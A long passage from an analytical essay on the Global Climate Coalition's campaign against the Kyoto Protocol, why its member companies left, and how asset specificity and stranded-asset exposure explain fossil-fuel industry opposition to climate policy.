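The benefit of an emission limit is the climate damage it prevents. Suppose a limit costs $100 billion and prevents $130 billion in damage. A study that counts only the cost will report a $100 billion loss, and its calculations may all be correct, even though the limit would leave the country $30 billion better off. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of the coalition's studies, later acknowledged that the costs of inaction had deliberately not been fully examined, so the studies were incomplete.

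The coalition's cost estimates were also higher than the government's. In June 1998, while trying to stop the Senate from ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, the coalition circulated a study by the forecasting firm WEFA that put the direct cost at $2,700 for a family of four. That August, a trade newsletter cited another study the coalition had sponsored, which estimated economic losses of up to $120 billion, at least ten times the White House's estimate of $7 billion to $12 billion. The administration also had a reason to prefer a low number because it was promoting the treaty, so the gap alone does not show which estimate was more accurate.

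### Publicity

The coalition hired E. Bruce Harrison's public relations firm after Bill Clinton won the presidency in November 1992. By May 1995 the firm's program had produced 115 articles that mentioned the coalition, along with press briefings in New York, Washington and Berlin and reports for talk radio.

In July 1995 the coalition's board received a plan that shifted the emphasis from scientific uncertainty to economic consequences. Governments had agreed in Berlin that April to negotiate binding targets, and the Global Climate Coalition expected the economic argument to attract more attention, especially if "people on Main Street" could see what was at stake for them. The planners proposed to concentrate on at most ten regions, chosen to reach important members of Congress. In each region they would find the largest employers and recruit local business leaders to speak to civic clubs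 and newspaper editors. They would also look for economists willing to sign opinion articles. The messages were about lost jobs, higher energy bills, the surrender of American energy policy to international officials, and continued doubt about the science.

The largest campaign came from an allied group, the Global Climate Information Project, which the coalition and several trade associations set up in September 1997. The project spent $13 million on publicity against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. It warned of higher gasoline prices and attacked the exemption of developing countries with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." The campaign's budget was more than one and a half times the coalition's total known spending, so the coalition's own accounts greatly understate the opposition's resources.

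O'Keefe, who led the coalition at the time, considered the campaign very successful at mobilizing the public against the treaty. Brulle cites no polling to test his claim.

### Lobbying governments

In the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, the coalition argued for voluntary measures and new technology. At Rio, its representatives insisted that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as industrialized ones. Brulle believes they chose this condition because developing countries would never accept it, which would rule out binding cuts for anyone. Governments settled on a nonbinding aim, and the coalition then urged the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did by voice vote in October 1992.

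The convention required each country to draw up a national plan. The coalition testified to Congress four times in 1993, arguing that existing laws were adequate and that any new measures should be voluntary. That October the Clinton administration published a plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role" in that choice.

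The coalition had less success at the first conference of the convention's members, in Berlin in 1995. It sent 25 people, but governments still agreed to negotiate targets with fixed dates. In its communications plan that summer, the coalition conceded that talking to the State Department directly would change the American position only "at the margin", if at all. It thought members of Congress might have more influence, but they had no climate bill to consider, so it wanted to create interest in one.

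The coalition still met senior administration officials at least ten times in 1996 and 1997. Its representatives also attended the negotiations under the names of other organizations. At the 1996 Geneva conference, 28 delegates registered for the coalition, and 17 more people from its member companies wore the badges of eight other organizations.

Opponents of the coming climate treaty had their best opportunity in the Senate, because ratification requires a two-thirds majority and 34 senators can block it. In July 1997 Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, put forward a resolution opposing any climate agreement that did not also commit developing countries to limits, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition helped the two senators find support, and O'Keefe said it was meeting members of Congress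 every week. The resolution passed by 95 votes to none.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-304*, from the same month, lists O'Keefe as a witness alongside Kevin Fay of the International Climate Change Partnership. Some carmakers were considering this business group as an alternative to the coalition. Fay had earlier directed the CFC industry's alliance when it announced its support for international limits.

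The resolution was not legally binding, and the administration negotiated the Kyoto Protocol that December. Because the treaty exempted developing countries, it did not meet the Senate's first condition, and Clinton never submitted the treaty for ratification.

### How much difference it made

The boldest claims about the coalition's influence come from Harrison's public relations firm. In undated promotional material, the firm took credit for turning around press coverage of climate science and for influencing the administration's choice of a voluntary plan. The firm had an incentive to make these claims to attract clients, whether or not they were true.

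The evidence that historians quote most often comes from State Department talking points reproduced in Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting*. Staff wrote them for Under Secretary Paula Dobriansky before she met the coalition on June 21, 2001, and advised her to tell its representatives that President George W. Bush had "rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Bush had announced his decision almost three months earlier, as the date of a diplomatic cable in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Doubtful on Timely Option to Climate Pact* shows. The sentence was a courtesy to guests, written after the decision, and does not explain what had persuaded him. It is better evidence that the coalition had access to officials, which other lobbies also had. Dobriansky's staff prepared her for a July meeting with Don Pearlman, who ran a separate group called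 the Climate Council and advised the Saudi delegation at the climate talks, according to Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting*.

The size of the Byrd–Hagel vote is a reason to doubt that one lobby produced it, although it looks like the coalition's greatest success. Even if the coalition had changed the minds of thirty senators, the resolution would have passed by 65 to 30 without its help, with almost twice as many votes as it takes to block a treaty. The Senate's conditions were also easy to support. Senators who wanted a climate treaty could vote for them as bargaining instructions, and few senators would vote for serious harm to the economy. The administration also wanted more from developing countries. The State Department's *The Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (1998), a fact sheet promoting the treaty, called their participation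 so far a "down payment" and acknowledged that "more needs to be done".

The coalition may still have influenced the terms on which the senators voted. It had been telling Congress since 1990 that any agreement must include developing countries and that limits would damage the economy, and both points appear in the resolution. Labor unions, coal-state politicians and other business groups had their own reasons to raise these points, and Brulle does not try to separate the coalition's contribution from theirs. He notes that the United States adopted no limits on carbon emissions while the coalition existed, but that many other forces also worked against such limits.

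The coalition's record suggests that its influence was more modest. It got the outcomes it wanted in 1992, when the first Bush administration also opposed binding targets, and in 1993, when a voluntary plan spared Clinton a fight with Congress. It lost in Berlin, Geneva and Kyoto, where other governments were pressing for binding limits. It was most useful to politicians already reluctant to act, because it gave them cost estimates, local allies and arguments.

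The coalition's members seem to have seen its value in much the same way. After Kyoto, the coalition and the information project tried to raise money for another campaign against ratification. Most companies thought the Byrd–Hagel vote and the Republican majority in the Senate were enough protection, and a coalition official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it."

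## Why companies left the coalition, and how the opposition continued

BP, the British oil company, left the coalition before the Kyoto conference of December 1997. By March 2000 the coalition had also lost Shell, Texaco, three carmakers and the largest electric utility in the United States. Most of the American companies whose views are on record still opposed the Kyoto Protocol when they left, so they must have left for reasons other than support for it.

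### The departures

Accounts disagree about when BP left the coalition. Brulle gives October 1996. *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001), a business-school case study based partly on interviews with oil company officials, also gives 1996. The environmental writer Lester Brown dates it to 1997, according to edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership of global climate*. Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* gives 1998, but it also dates Shell's exit a year too early.

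The confusion probably comes from a speech by BP's chief executive, John Browne, at Stanford University in May 1997. He said the time to consider climate policy was when a link between greenhouse gases and climate change "cannot be discounted", and later accounts cite this as BP's reason for leaving. If Brulle's date is right, BP left quietly and explained why seven months later.

Shell's European headquarters supported the Kyoto targets, while its American subsidiary belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which rejected them. In April 1998 Shell said it would not renew the membership, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998) reported.

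Five more companies left between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000, according to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*. Ford was the first of these, and the coalition's spokesman called it the first American company to leave (Bradsher 1999, *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition*). But Sandor (2017) lists two American companies, American Electric Power and Dow Chemical, among the earlier departures. Trellis' *Texaco Effective Emissions Management* gives the month Texaco resigned.

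| Company | Date of exit | Stated reason | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | By 1997 | None given | edie |
| BP | October 1996, or 1997 | Climate change was a serious enough possibility to plan for without waiting for proof | Brulle; van den Hove and colleagues |
| Shell | April 1998 | It backed the Kyoto targets and the coalition did not | Oil & Gas Journal |
| American Electric Power, Dow Chemical | Before December 1999 | None given | Sandor |
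| Ford | December 1999 | Membership had become an "impediment" to pursuing its environmental aims credibly | Bradsher |
| DaimlerChrysler | January 2000 | Evidence of warming was growing, and it preferred to speak for itself or through broader groups | Dunn |
| Texaco | February 2000 | It wanted to speak for itself or through broader groups | Dunn; Trellis |
| Southern Company | December 1999 to March 2000 | None given | Dunn |
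| General Motors | March 2000 | It had adopted "more of a global focus" | Dunn |

The table is probably incomplete. The Climate Investigations Center counts nine companies that left from 1996 to 2000, including five oil companies but only two carmakers and one utility. If it is right about the oil companies, at least twelve companies left.

### What the companies disagreed with

BP and Shell had come to accept limits on emissions, for reasons that had much to do with European politics, but the American companies had not. General Motors' spokesman said leaving "really doesn't reflect any change in our position", according to CorpWatch's news report *USA*. Ford still objected that the treaty exempted developing countries. Texaco denied any fundamental difference with the coalition, according to Upstream's *Texaco quits anti-Kyoto lobby group* (2000).

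Glenn Kelly, the coalition's executive director, said of Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Texaco that "not one of them has struck a position that differs from the GCC" (edie). Kelly had an interest in playing down the departures, but the companies described their positions in much the same way. DaimlerChrysler and Texaco had talked of working through broader groups, yet Dunn found that none of the five companies had tried to join one of the more moderate business groups on climate.

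Some of the companies that left disagreed with the coalition about the science. Texaco said it wanted to move beyond "the protracted debate about the adequacy of the science." In its 2001 climate report, Ford said it had questioned the science in the early 1990s, but that in the late 1990s "we started listening." Its chairman, William Clay Ford Jr., told Greenpeace that anyone who still doubted the risk was "in denial", according to *Global Climate Coalition*, a page on SourceWatch, a wiki that tracks corporate lobbying. An association of foreign carmakers had similar concerns earlier. Its staff internally summed up the coalition's message as "there is no scientific basis for global warming", and the association seems to have left by late 1998.

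A company could accept that the climate was warming and still oppose the Kyoto Protocol as expensive and unfair. The coalition had combined these objections with doubts about the science, and by 1999 the doubts embarrassed companies that could oppose the treaty without them.

### Why membership stopped being worth it

Brulle attributes most of the departures to shareholder resolutions and to a campaign by Ozone Action, an American environmental group. The Global Climate Coalition (1999) also blamed Ford's exit on "misinformation by fringe environmental groups such as Ozone Action". The coalition did not want to credit its opponents, so this is fairly good evidence that the campaign mattered, though blaming activists was also more convenient than admitting that a board member found the coalition embarrassing.

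Ford had also changed its leadership. In October 1997 its chairman, Alexander Trotman, met President Clinton with the heads of General Motors and Chrysler to argue against a treaty, and then, outside the White House, criticized the administration's position. William Clay Ford Jr., who had long supported environmental causes, replaced him at the beginning of 1999. The Global Climate Coalition (2000) attributed DaimlerChrysler's departure to its new German owners, saying European companies worked under different political expectations.

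In 1999 investors filed shareholder resolutions asking Exxon and Mobil to report what they were doing about global warming and what liabilities they might face for doing too little. The resolutions won only 5.4% of the vote at Exxon and 5.18% at Mobil. Exxon, a board member of the coalition since 1989, was not among the companies that left. Brian Flannery, who managed ExxonMobil's climate science program, told van den Hove and colleagues that the company's position was not affecting its business.

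Membership had also become less valuable, because most companies expected the Byrd–Hagel vote to keep the Senate from ratifying the treaty. Suppose the vote had reduced the chance of ratification to 2%, and the coalition's work would lower it to 1%. For a company that would lose $10 million under the treaty, that work would be worth $100,000, or ten times the highest dues of 1994. But, as in Olson's argument, the company would get almost all of this benefit even if it left. The coalition's bad reputation gave companies a further reason to go, since those that left in 1999 escaped the criticism.

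### From companies to associations

In March 2000, just after General Motors left, the coalition announced that it would limit membership to trade associations, so individual companies could no longer join. Kelly presented the change as a way to return the debate to policy. SourceWatch instead explains it as a way for companies to support the coalition through their associations without risking boycotts. It cites no internal document stating this motive, but the change would have had that effect whatever the coalition intended.

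Fifteen associations remained when the coalition closed, according to National Journal's *This Corporate Group Ran Out of Gas* (2002). One was the American Petroleum Institute (API). BP and Shell had publicly left the coalition but were still dues-paying members of the API.

The coalition's last statement to Congress, in July 2001, opposed a bill on power station emissions. Brulle says the coalition became inactive that summer, and it announced its end on January 29, 2002.

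### Collapse or victory

Coalition spokesman Frank Maisano told *National Journal* that the group closed because it had persuaded the government not to adopt the Kyoto Protocol. In its closing notice, the coalition said it had "served its purpose" and that Congress and the administration both now rejected mandatory cuts. Miller's *Global Climate Coalition Disbands* reported this explanation but added that the coalition had lost influence as major companies resigned.

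The coalition's annual spending fell from over $2 million in 1997 to about $550,000 in 2001. The largest companies had left at least a year before President Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001, so their departure was not a response to that victory.

But the coalition's decline did not reliably show how much opposition remained or what American policy would be. Many former members had kept their views, and some had left because they expected the treaty to fail. In 2000 Lester Brown took the departures as a sign that the United States was ready to lead on climate again, but within a year Bush had withdrawn from the treaty.

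The expectation of winning helped weaken the coalition, which collapsed as an organization of companies but got the result it wanted.

### Belonging to both sides

Trade associations made it easier for a company to hold two positions at once. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change organized a council of companies that supported early action on climate change, and BP joined it while staying in API. BP told API not to use BP's dues for work against climate policy.

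A condition like this is hard to make effective. Suppose an association collects $100 million and spends $5 million of it on a campaign. If a member that contributes $10 million insists that its money not fund the campaign, the association will pay for it out of the other $90 million. The campaign shrinks only if members who contribute more than $95 million in total impose the condition.

Companies have other reasons to belong to API. The French company TotalFinaElf never joined the coalition but was a member of API. Its environmental director, Bernard Tramier, told van den Hove and colleagues that API was "completely different" because it was the industry's general trade association, and membership was normal for any company operating in the United States. He also said that some competitors had gained a lot of publicity by leaving the coalition conspicuously. His company had gained no such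 publicity, so he was not a neutral judge, but his distinction is reasonable. A company that leaves a general trade association ends its part in the climate lobbying, but it also loses technical services and a voice on taxes, safety and trade.

About twenty years after the first departures, the same companies began to review their memberships more systematically. In April 2019 Shell announced it would leave American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' association, because of "material misalignment" on climate policy, as Axios' *Shell will leave lobbying group in climate policy split* (2019) reported. The disagreements included the Paris climate agreement and carbon pricing. But Shell stayed in API, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and seven other associations despite "some misalignment", according to SEJ's *Shell Quits Trade Group Over Climate-Change Positions*. In 2020 BP left the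 refiners' association and two western oil and gas groups, as AFP's *BP leaving three US trade bodies after climate review* (2020) reported.

Companies also left groups that supported limits. *Three Firms Quit Climate Lobby* (Lorinc, 2010) reported that BP America, ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar quit the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental organizations, in February 2010. They left over the direction of climate legislation, particularly its concessions to coal. A company that belongs to groups on both sides has some influence over a law if one looks likely to pass and a share in the opposition if it does not. Memberships are therefore weak evidence of what a company wants, and its requests during discussion of a particular bill are better evidence.

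### The oil industry's own campaigns

API had been campaigning independently of the coalition for years. In 1993 it fought President Clinton's proposal to tax the energy content of fuels, and it later claimed on its website to have assembled a coalition that stopped the tax "in its tracks." According to SourceWatch, API paid a public relations firm $1.8 million to generate letters and telephone calls. Rafe Pomerance, a former State Department official, thought API and the Global Climate Coalition had together spent $7 million or $8 million fighting the tax, but he was recalling the figure seven years later.

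In April 1998, five days after Shell announced its exit, the *New York Times* reported on a leaked API memo that proposed a new campaign on climate science. A working group that included people from Exxon, Chevron and Southern Company had drafted the plan. They wanted to recruit scientists who doubted the mainstream view and train them to speak to the press. One aim, quoted by van den Hove and colleagues, was "undercutting the prevailing scientific wisdom". The drafters thought that defeating Kyoto would not be enough, and wrote that unless climate change became a "non-issue", "there may be no moment when we can declare victory for our efforts."

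The memo is good evidence of what its authors intended, but it was a draft and does not show how much of the plan API or its members later paid for.

Exxon was also lobbying foreign governments. In October 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry conference in Beijing that he hoped Asian governments would "work with us to resist policies that could strangle economic growth." If developing countries had followed his advice, the coalition could have kept objecting indefinitely that the treaty exempted them.

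In early 1998 Exxon said on its website that the climate was too complex for projections to reliably link human activity to future warming. Its own scientists had been recording such projections since the 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compared projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test, and the average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade.

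An accurate forecast may still have been uncertain when it was made, so accuracy alone does not prove that Exxon was dishonest. Some of the projections also came from outside researchers whose work Exxon's scientists had reproduced. But Exxon's scientists had found models useful enough to keep making projections with them, while the company told the public that such models could not settle the question.

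Exxon's public position softened at the end of 1998. Flannery wrote in 1999 that climate change was "a legitimate concern", and the company acknowledged in a 2000 advertisement that it might pose long-term risks. Exxon still opposed mandatory limits, and now argued that new technology would reduce the risk. Like Ford and Texaco, it gave up some of its doubts about the science without changing its view of the treaty.

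### What the spending figures measure

The industry's political spending is best documented for campaign donations, which parties and candidates must disclose. Using these records, Van den Hove and colleagues report that oil and gas donations in federal elections totaled $122 million from 1990 to 2000. Republicans' share rose from 60% in the 1990 elections to 78% in 2000. Exxon gave about $2.9 million of this from 1991 to 1998.

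Common Cause, an American group that campaigns for limits on political money, estimated that the coalition's members had given more than $63 million in political donations, a figure repeated in the Christian Science Monitor article *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*. The members included carmakers, railroads and chemical companies with many other interests in Washington. The total does not measure spending on climate policy, because donors do not have to say which issue a donation is for.

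Lobbying reports give a closer measure because they list the subjects discussed. Robert Brulle's *The climate lobby* (2018) used them to estimate that organizations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016, about 4% of all reported lobbying spending. Electric utilities, fossil fuel companies and transportation companies together spent roughly ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies.

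The total averages about $120 million a year, or sixty times what the coalition spent in its busiest year. But it covers spending on every side of the debate, including by companies that wanted a bill to pass or wanted better terms in it. The reports also give one sum for all the subjects a company lobbied on, so any figure for climate alone depends on an estimate of how much of that sum went to climate.

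*Lobbying and Green Transition in Fossil Fuel Sector* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how listed American oil and gas companies invested after lobbying, using data from 2000 to 2019. In the year after lobbying, companies increased their capital spending by 5.8% and their oil and gas reserves by 24.7% compared with companies that did not lobby. They did not put significant resources into cutting pollution or developing cleaner technology.

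A company planning to drill more has more reason to lobby, so its investment plans may explain its lobbying rather than the reverse. Shen and colleagues try to correct for this with an instrumental variable, which affects whether a company lobbies but should affect its investment only through the lobbying. They get similar results and conclude that lobbying delays the move away from fossil fuels. The strength of that conclusion depends on the variable having no other connection to investment, which the data cannot fully confirm.

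Much lobbying also remains undisclosed. In a June 2025 briefing on Britain, listed in its *Fossil Fuels*, the think tank InfluenceMap reported a major gap between the climate lobbying it could identify and what companies and the government disclosed. InfluenceMap campaigns for stronger climate policy and decides for itself what counts as climate lobbying, so its estimate is less certain than a figure from official filings, though those filings omit any lobbying that companies don't report.

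## How assets that cannot be put to other uses create opposition

Lobbying reports record what companies spend to influence climate policy, but not how much they would lose if the lobbying failed. That loss depends largely on what else a company could do with its mines, power stations and factories. Economists use the term "asset specificity" for how much value an asset loses when its owner moves it from its present use to the next best one.

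### What a ban would cost

Suppose a chemical plant is worth 100 and would be worth 70 if its owner converted it to make something else. A ban on its current product would cost the owner 30. An oil field might also be worth 100, but its land and equipment might fetch only 5 if oil sales were banned, so its owner would lose 95. Each owner's loss is their exposure to a ban.

If lobbying cuts the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points, it is worth up to 3 to the chemical company and up to 9.5 to the oil company. If it costs 5, only the oil company would pay for it. An effect of this size is plausible for a whole industry's lobbying. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) cites an estimate by Meng and Rode that lobbying made the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 13 percentage points less likely to become law. The bill, which failed, would have created a national cap-and-trade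 system, which limits total emissions and divides them into permits that companies can buy and sell.

Most rules are milder than a ban, so 3 and 9.5 are upper limits. Being able to convert an asset reduces its owner's loss only if the rule is strict enough. If a tax cut each asset's value in its present use from 100 to 80, both owners would keep operating and lose 20. If it cut the value to 40, the chemical company would convert its plant and lose 30, while the oil company would lose 60.

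DuPont's position was more like the chemical company's. It needed new factories to make CFC substitutes, but it could sell the substitutes to many of its existing customers.

### Why delay is enough

A company can benefit from lobbying even if it only delays a law. Suppose a coal-fired power station would earn 10 a year for the next 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, an income of 10 a year for *n* years is worth 10 × (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ) / 0.08 today, which is about 98 for 20 years and 67 for ten. If a law would otherwise close the station immediately, a ten-year delay preserves about 68% of the station's value, and even a one-year delay preserves 9%.

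The Global Climate Coalition asked for more research and voluntary programs. Neither would have settled whether to limit emissions, but a company whose power station had no other use would have gained most of what it wanted from ten years of either.

Delaying a climate policy does not necessarily weaken opposition to it. A company that spends a ten-year delay building another power station will then have 20 years of income from that station to defend. Shen and colleagues found that American oil and gas companies invested more after lobbying, which fits this pattern, though the companies may have planned the investment before they lobbied.

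### Assets and political power

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) bases a theory of climate politics on losses in the value of assets that cannot be put to other uses. It divides owners into two groups. One group owns climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, which contribute to warming and lose value when governments act against it. The other owns climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses, fisheries and farms in dry regions, which lose value as the climate warms. The theory counts skills as assets too, so a coal miner who would earn less in the solar industry has much the same problem as the owner of the mine.

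Many owners have both kinds of asset, so the theory places them along a spectrum by their mix and how cheaply they could change it. Oil companies are near one end because their reserves, refineries and drilling technology have value only in producing fossil fuels. Insurers, which pay for storm and flood damage, are near the other end. Investment funds are in between and can move their money quickly.

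Selling an asset does not remove opposition to a law that would reduce its value. If the buyer of a coal mine expects strict climate policy, they will pay less for the mine and the seller takes the loss. If the buyer does not expect it, the price does not fall, but the buyer now has the same reason to fight the policy that the seller had.

The theory also assumes that owners' power increases with the value of their assets. A valuable industry has more money for lobbying, and politicians hesitate to harm it even when it does not lobby. A climate law that makes coal mines less valuable therefore leaves their owners less able to fight the next law. If the owners block the first law, they keep their income and their influence.

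Colgan and colleagues call a conflict existential when it threatens to eliminate something central to an owner. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, so even a complete ban did not threaten the company's survival, but a ban on fossil fuels would remove most of an oil company's business.

Colgan and colleagues point out that Saudi Arabia worked to undermine an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Emissions cuts anywhere reduce demand for Saudi oil, so this makes more sense as an attempt to stop anyone from cutting emissions than as free riding, which scholars have often blamed for weak climate policy. A free rider hopes to benefit from other countries' cuts and should therefore welcome them.

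Their account of the history is less convincing. They say that until the mid-1990s, fossil fuel owners relied on their importance to the economy and put little effort into opposing environmentalists. Yet the Global Climate Coalition and the American Petroleum Institute were already campaigning in those years, although the coalition's small budget suggests that opposition still cost little.

Under this theory, owners can change sides as their assets change. Some carmakers that expect to profit from electric vehicles now support policies they used to resist. According to Noema's *It’s Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters*, Ford and General Motors lobbied to keep an American tax credit for buyers of electric cars because its repeal would mean cutting back their battery production. Battery-making machinery may have few other uses, so asset specificity can give a company a reason to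 defend a climate policy as well as to oppose one.

Governments could also reduce opposition by compensating owners for their losses. An oil company that received 95 for its field would have no financial reason to fight the ban. Colgan and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments could take over the pension obligations of failing coal companies. But an owner who expects a better offer later will refuse the current one and keep earning from the asset in the meantime.

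Colgan and colleagues present asset values as a first approximation, which does not fully explain some cases. Norway has large oil reserves but is relatively favorable to climate policy, partly because it has been moving its oil wealth into a fund that can hold other assets. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people, the company that runs the coal mine and power stations employs 8,000. Coal is also part of the town's culture, which includes devotion to the patron saint of miners, so residents may defend the mine even if they do not work there.

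### Who might outweigh the owners of fossil fuels

Matthew Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, doubts that the owners of vulnerable assets will ever be a strong political force. He notes that insurers have pushed for climate policy less consistently than environmentalists once hoped, and that the Netherlands has given it only lukewarm support. He also cites the Maldives, a low-lying island state whose emissions roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2016 as it promoted tourism. The Maldives is a weak example, because it emits so little that cutting its emissions would barely slow sea level rise.

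Paterson's argument about timing is stronger. Greenhouse gases take at least a decade to have their full effect on the climate, and replacing a country's energy equipment takes at least another decade. By the time coastal owners feel that their survival is at stake, it may be too late to save their property.

Discounting makes the imbalance worse. At a discount rate of 8% a year, losing a house worth 100 in thirty years is equivalent to losing about 10 today, while the owner of the oil field would lose 95 from an immediate ban. The homeowner therefore has less reason to lobby, even though both would eventually lose nearly everything.

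Paterson would replace vulnerable assets in the theory with what he calls climate-saving assets, such as renewable energy and public transport. Their owners profit from climate policy as soon as it takes effect, and each new investment gives more people a reason to defend the policy. He also argues that a theory of assets leaves out much of the conflict over meat, driving and flying, because people may resist changing these habits for what they mean to them.

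Green's *Existential politics* (2025), a book that develops the earlier theory, comes closer to Paterson's version. She describes the main conflict as between the owners of fossil assets, who are rich and well established, and the owners of green assets, who have less influence. According to Champatsingh's summary of the book, *Existential Politics* (2025), Green wants to use international tax, finance and trade rules to constrain fossil asset owners and create more green asset owners.

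Green criticizes governments for focusing on measuring and pricing emissions. In *Effective climate policy targets economics, not emissions*, an edited interview, she says treating climate change as a technical problem "only buys time for fossil capital." The arithmetic of delay suggests this time is valuable. But a high enough carbon price would also make a coal mine worthless, so her objection applies better to the low prices governments have usually set than to carbon pricing itself.

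### How much value is at risk

A stranded asset loses much or all of its value before the end of its expected life, in this case because of climate policy or technological change. In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues estimated the possible losses in oil and gas production. They compared the profits investors had expected with the profits investors would expect if they came to believe climate policy would reduce demand. Lower demand lowers the price, and a field becomes unprofitable when the price falls below its break-even level.

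The lost profits came to more than $1 trillion in present value. Corporate Knights' *A trillion reasons to transition off fossil fuels* gives the study's figure as $1.4 trillion.

UKSIF (2025), a British association for sustainable finance, and Transition Risk Exeter more recently estimated the world's exposure at $2.28 trillion by 2040, according to Energy Voice. The news site described this as double an earlier estimate of $1.4 trillion, but it is only 63% higher. If the earlier figure is the one from Semieniuk and colleagues, it covered only oil and gas production, while the new one also includes coal and infrastructure. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that the risk has grown.

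Different assumptions can produce much larger estimates. Colgan and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the fossil fuel industry could lose $4 trillion if governments limited warming to 2°C.

Lobbying could protect only part of these sums. UKSIF's *Stranding* attributes the risk both to policy and to market pressures, including consumer choice and competition from renewable energy. A company that defeats a climate law will still lose customers if solar power is cheaper. UKSIF promotes sustainable investment, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the risk.

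To find out who would bear the losses, Semieniuk and colleagues traced 43,439 oil and gas assets through 1.8 million companies to their final owners. Most of the market risk fell on private investors, overwhelmingly in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many of these investors own fields abroad, and according to the University of Cambridge, cross-border ownership shifts a net 15% or more of the global risk to investors in OECD countries.

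Ordinary savers bear part of the risk through pension funds. UKSIF estimates Britain's total exposure at $141 billion, or $3,279 per working adult. Pension funds hold $19 billion of that, or about $440 per working adult.

Few people would campaign against a climate law to protect $440 of their pension, and many savers would also lose from climate change. But savers do not need to organize, because the oil company lobbies to protect the whole value of its fields. Its managers may also have more at stake than a typical shareholder, whose savings are spread over many companies.

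### Evidence from individual companies

If exposure creates opposition, the companies with the most to lose should lobby hardest. Leippold and colleagues tested something close to this, using federal lobbying reports filed from 2001 to 2025 by companies listed on American stock markets. Companies do not have to disclose which side of a bill they took, so the researchers inferred it from political donations. They classed climate lobbying as hostile to climate policy if the company's executives had given at least 75% of their donations to Republicans over three years, and as favorable if the same share had gone to Democrats. If the executives' donations were inconclusive, the researchers used the lobbyists' own donations.

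Executives give to Republicans for many reasons, so the method will misclassify some companies. The researchers checked it by having a language model read the descriptions of climate issues in the reports. More than three-quarters of the reports with such issues showed no clear position, but in the rest, the position generally matched the one inferred from donations. The inferred positions were also consistent with InfluenceMap's ratings of companies.

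Leippold and colleagues then compared companies in the same industry. Companies with carbon intensity (emissions relative to size) one standard deviation higher spent more on hostile lobbying relative to their assets, and the difference equaled 42% of the average. Spending on favorable lobbying did not rise with carbon intensity.

Electricity companies with one standard deviation more coal power relative to assets did more lobbying against climate policy, by an amount equal to 9% of the average. Companies with more nuclear power did more lobbying in favor of climate policy. Those with more renewable power did not, which fits poorly with Paterson's view that such assets will create a political force.

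These results fit the theory, but carbon intensity is an imperfect measure of asset specificity. Two companies may have equal emissions even though one could replace its equipment cheaply and the other would have to close. Dependence on coal is a closer measure, since a coal-fired power station has few other uses, though some owners can convert theirs to gas. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a company that expects its lobbying to succeed may put off reducing its emissions.

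Share prices indicate exposure more directly. Leippold and colleagues found that companies that lobbied more against climate policy gained value when the Waxman–Markey bill failed and lost value when politicians announced the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Investors evidently thought these companies had more to lose from climate policy. But share prices reflect all of a law's costs, including stranded equipment, so they do not isolate asset specificity either.

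Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, argue that managers whose investors demand quick profits oppose climate policy because they cannot accept its early costs. For example, a manufacturer might spend 100 on cleaner equipment today to gain 250 in ten years. If its investors use a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth about 153 today, so the investment is profitable. At 12%, the gain is worth about 80, which is less than the equipment costs.

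The study covered companies in polluting American industries from 2012 to 2020. The sample contained 744 companies that had made political donations and 11,881 chosen at random from those that had not. Each company's opposition score for a year was the percentage of its donations to the two main parties that went to Republicans, or zero if it gave nothing. The average score was only 1.19 because most companies gave nothing.

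To compare listed companies with private ones, the researchers gave more weight to private companies that resembled the listed ones in size, industry and location. They used the same method to compare companies with and without a large shareholder.

| Feature of the company | Comparison | Difference in opposition score |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | Listed against private | 0.9 higher |
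| A shareholder with over 25% | With against without | About 1 lower |
| Shares held by actively managed funds | 22.5 percentage points more | 1.1 higher |
| Shares held by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street | 7.5 percentage points more | 0.9 higher |
| Dividends and share buybacks | 2.2% of assets more | 0.7 higher |

These differences are large compared with the average, but the score reflects political activity as well as opposition to climate policy. A company that gives equally to both parties scores 50, while one that gives nothing scores zero, even if both have the same view of climate policy. Listed companies may score higher partly because they donate more often. This is less of a concern because Finnegan and Meckling got similar results when they replaced the score with membership of coalitions against climate policy. They describe their findings as correlations and cannot rule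 out that other differences between the companies explain them.

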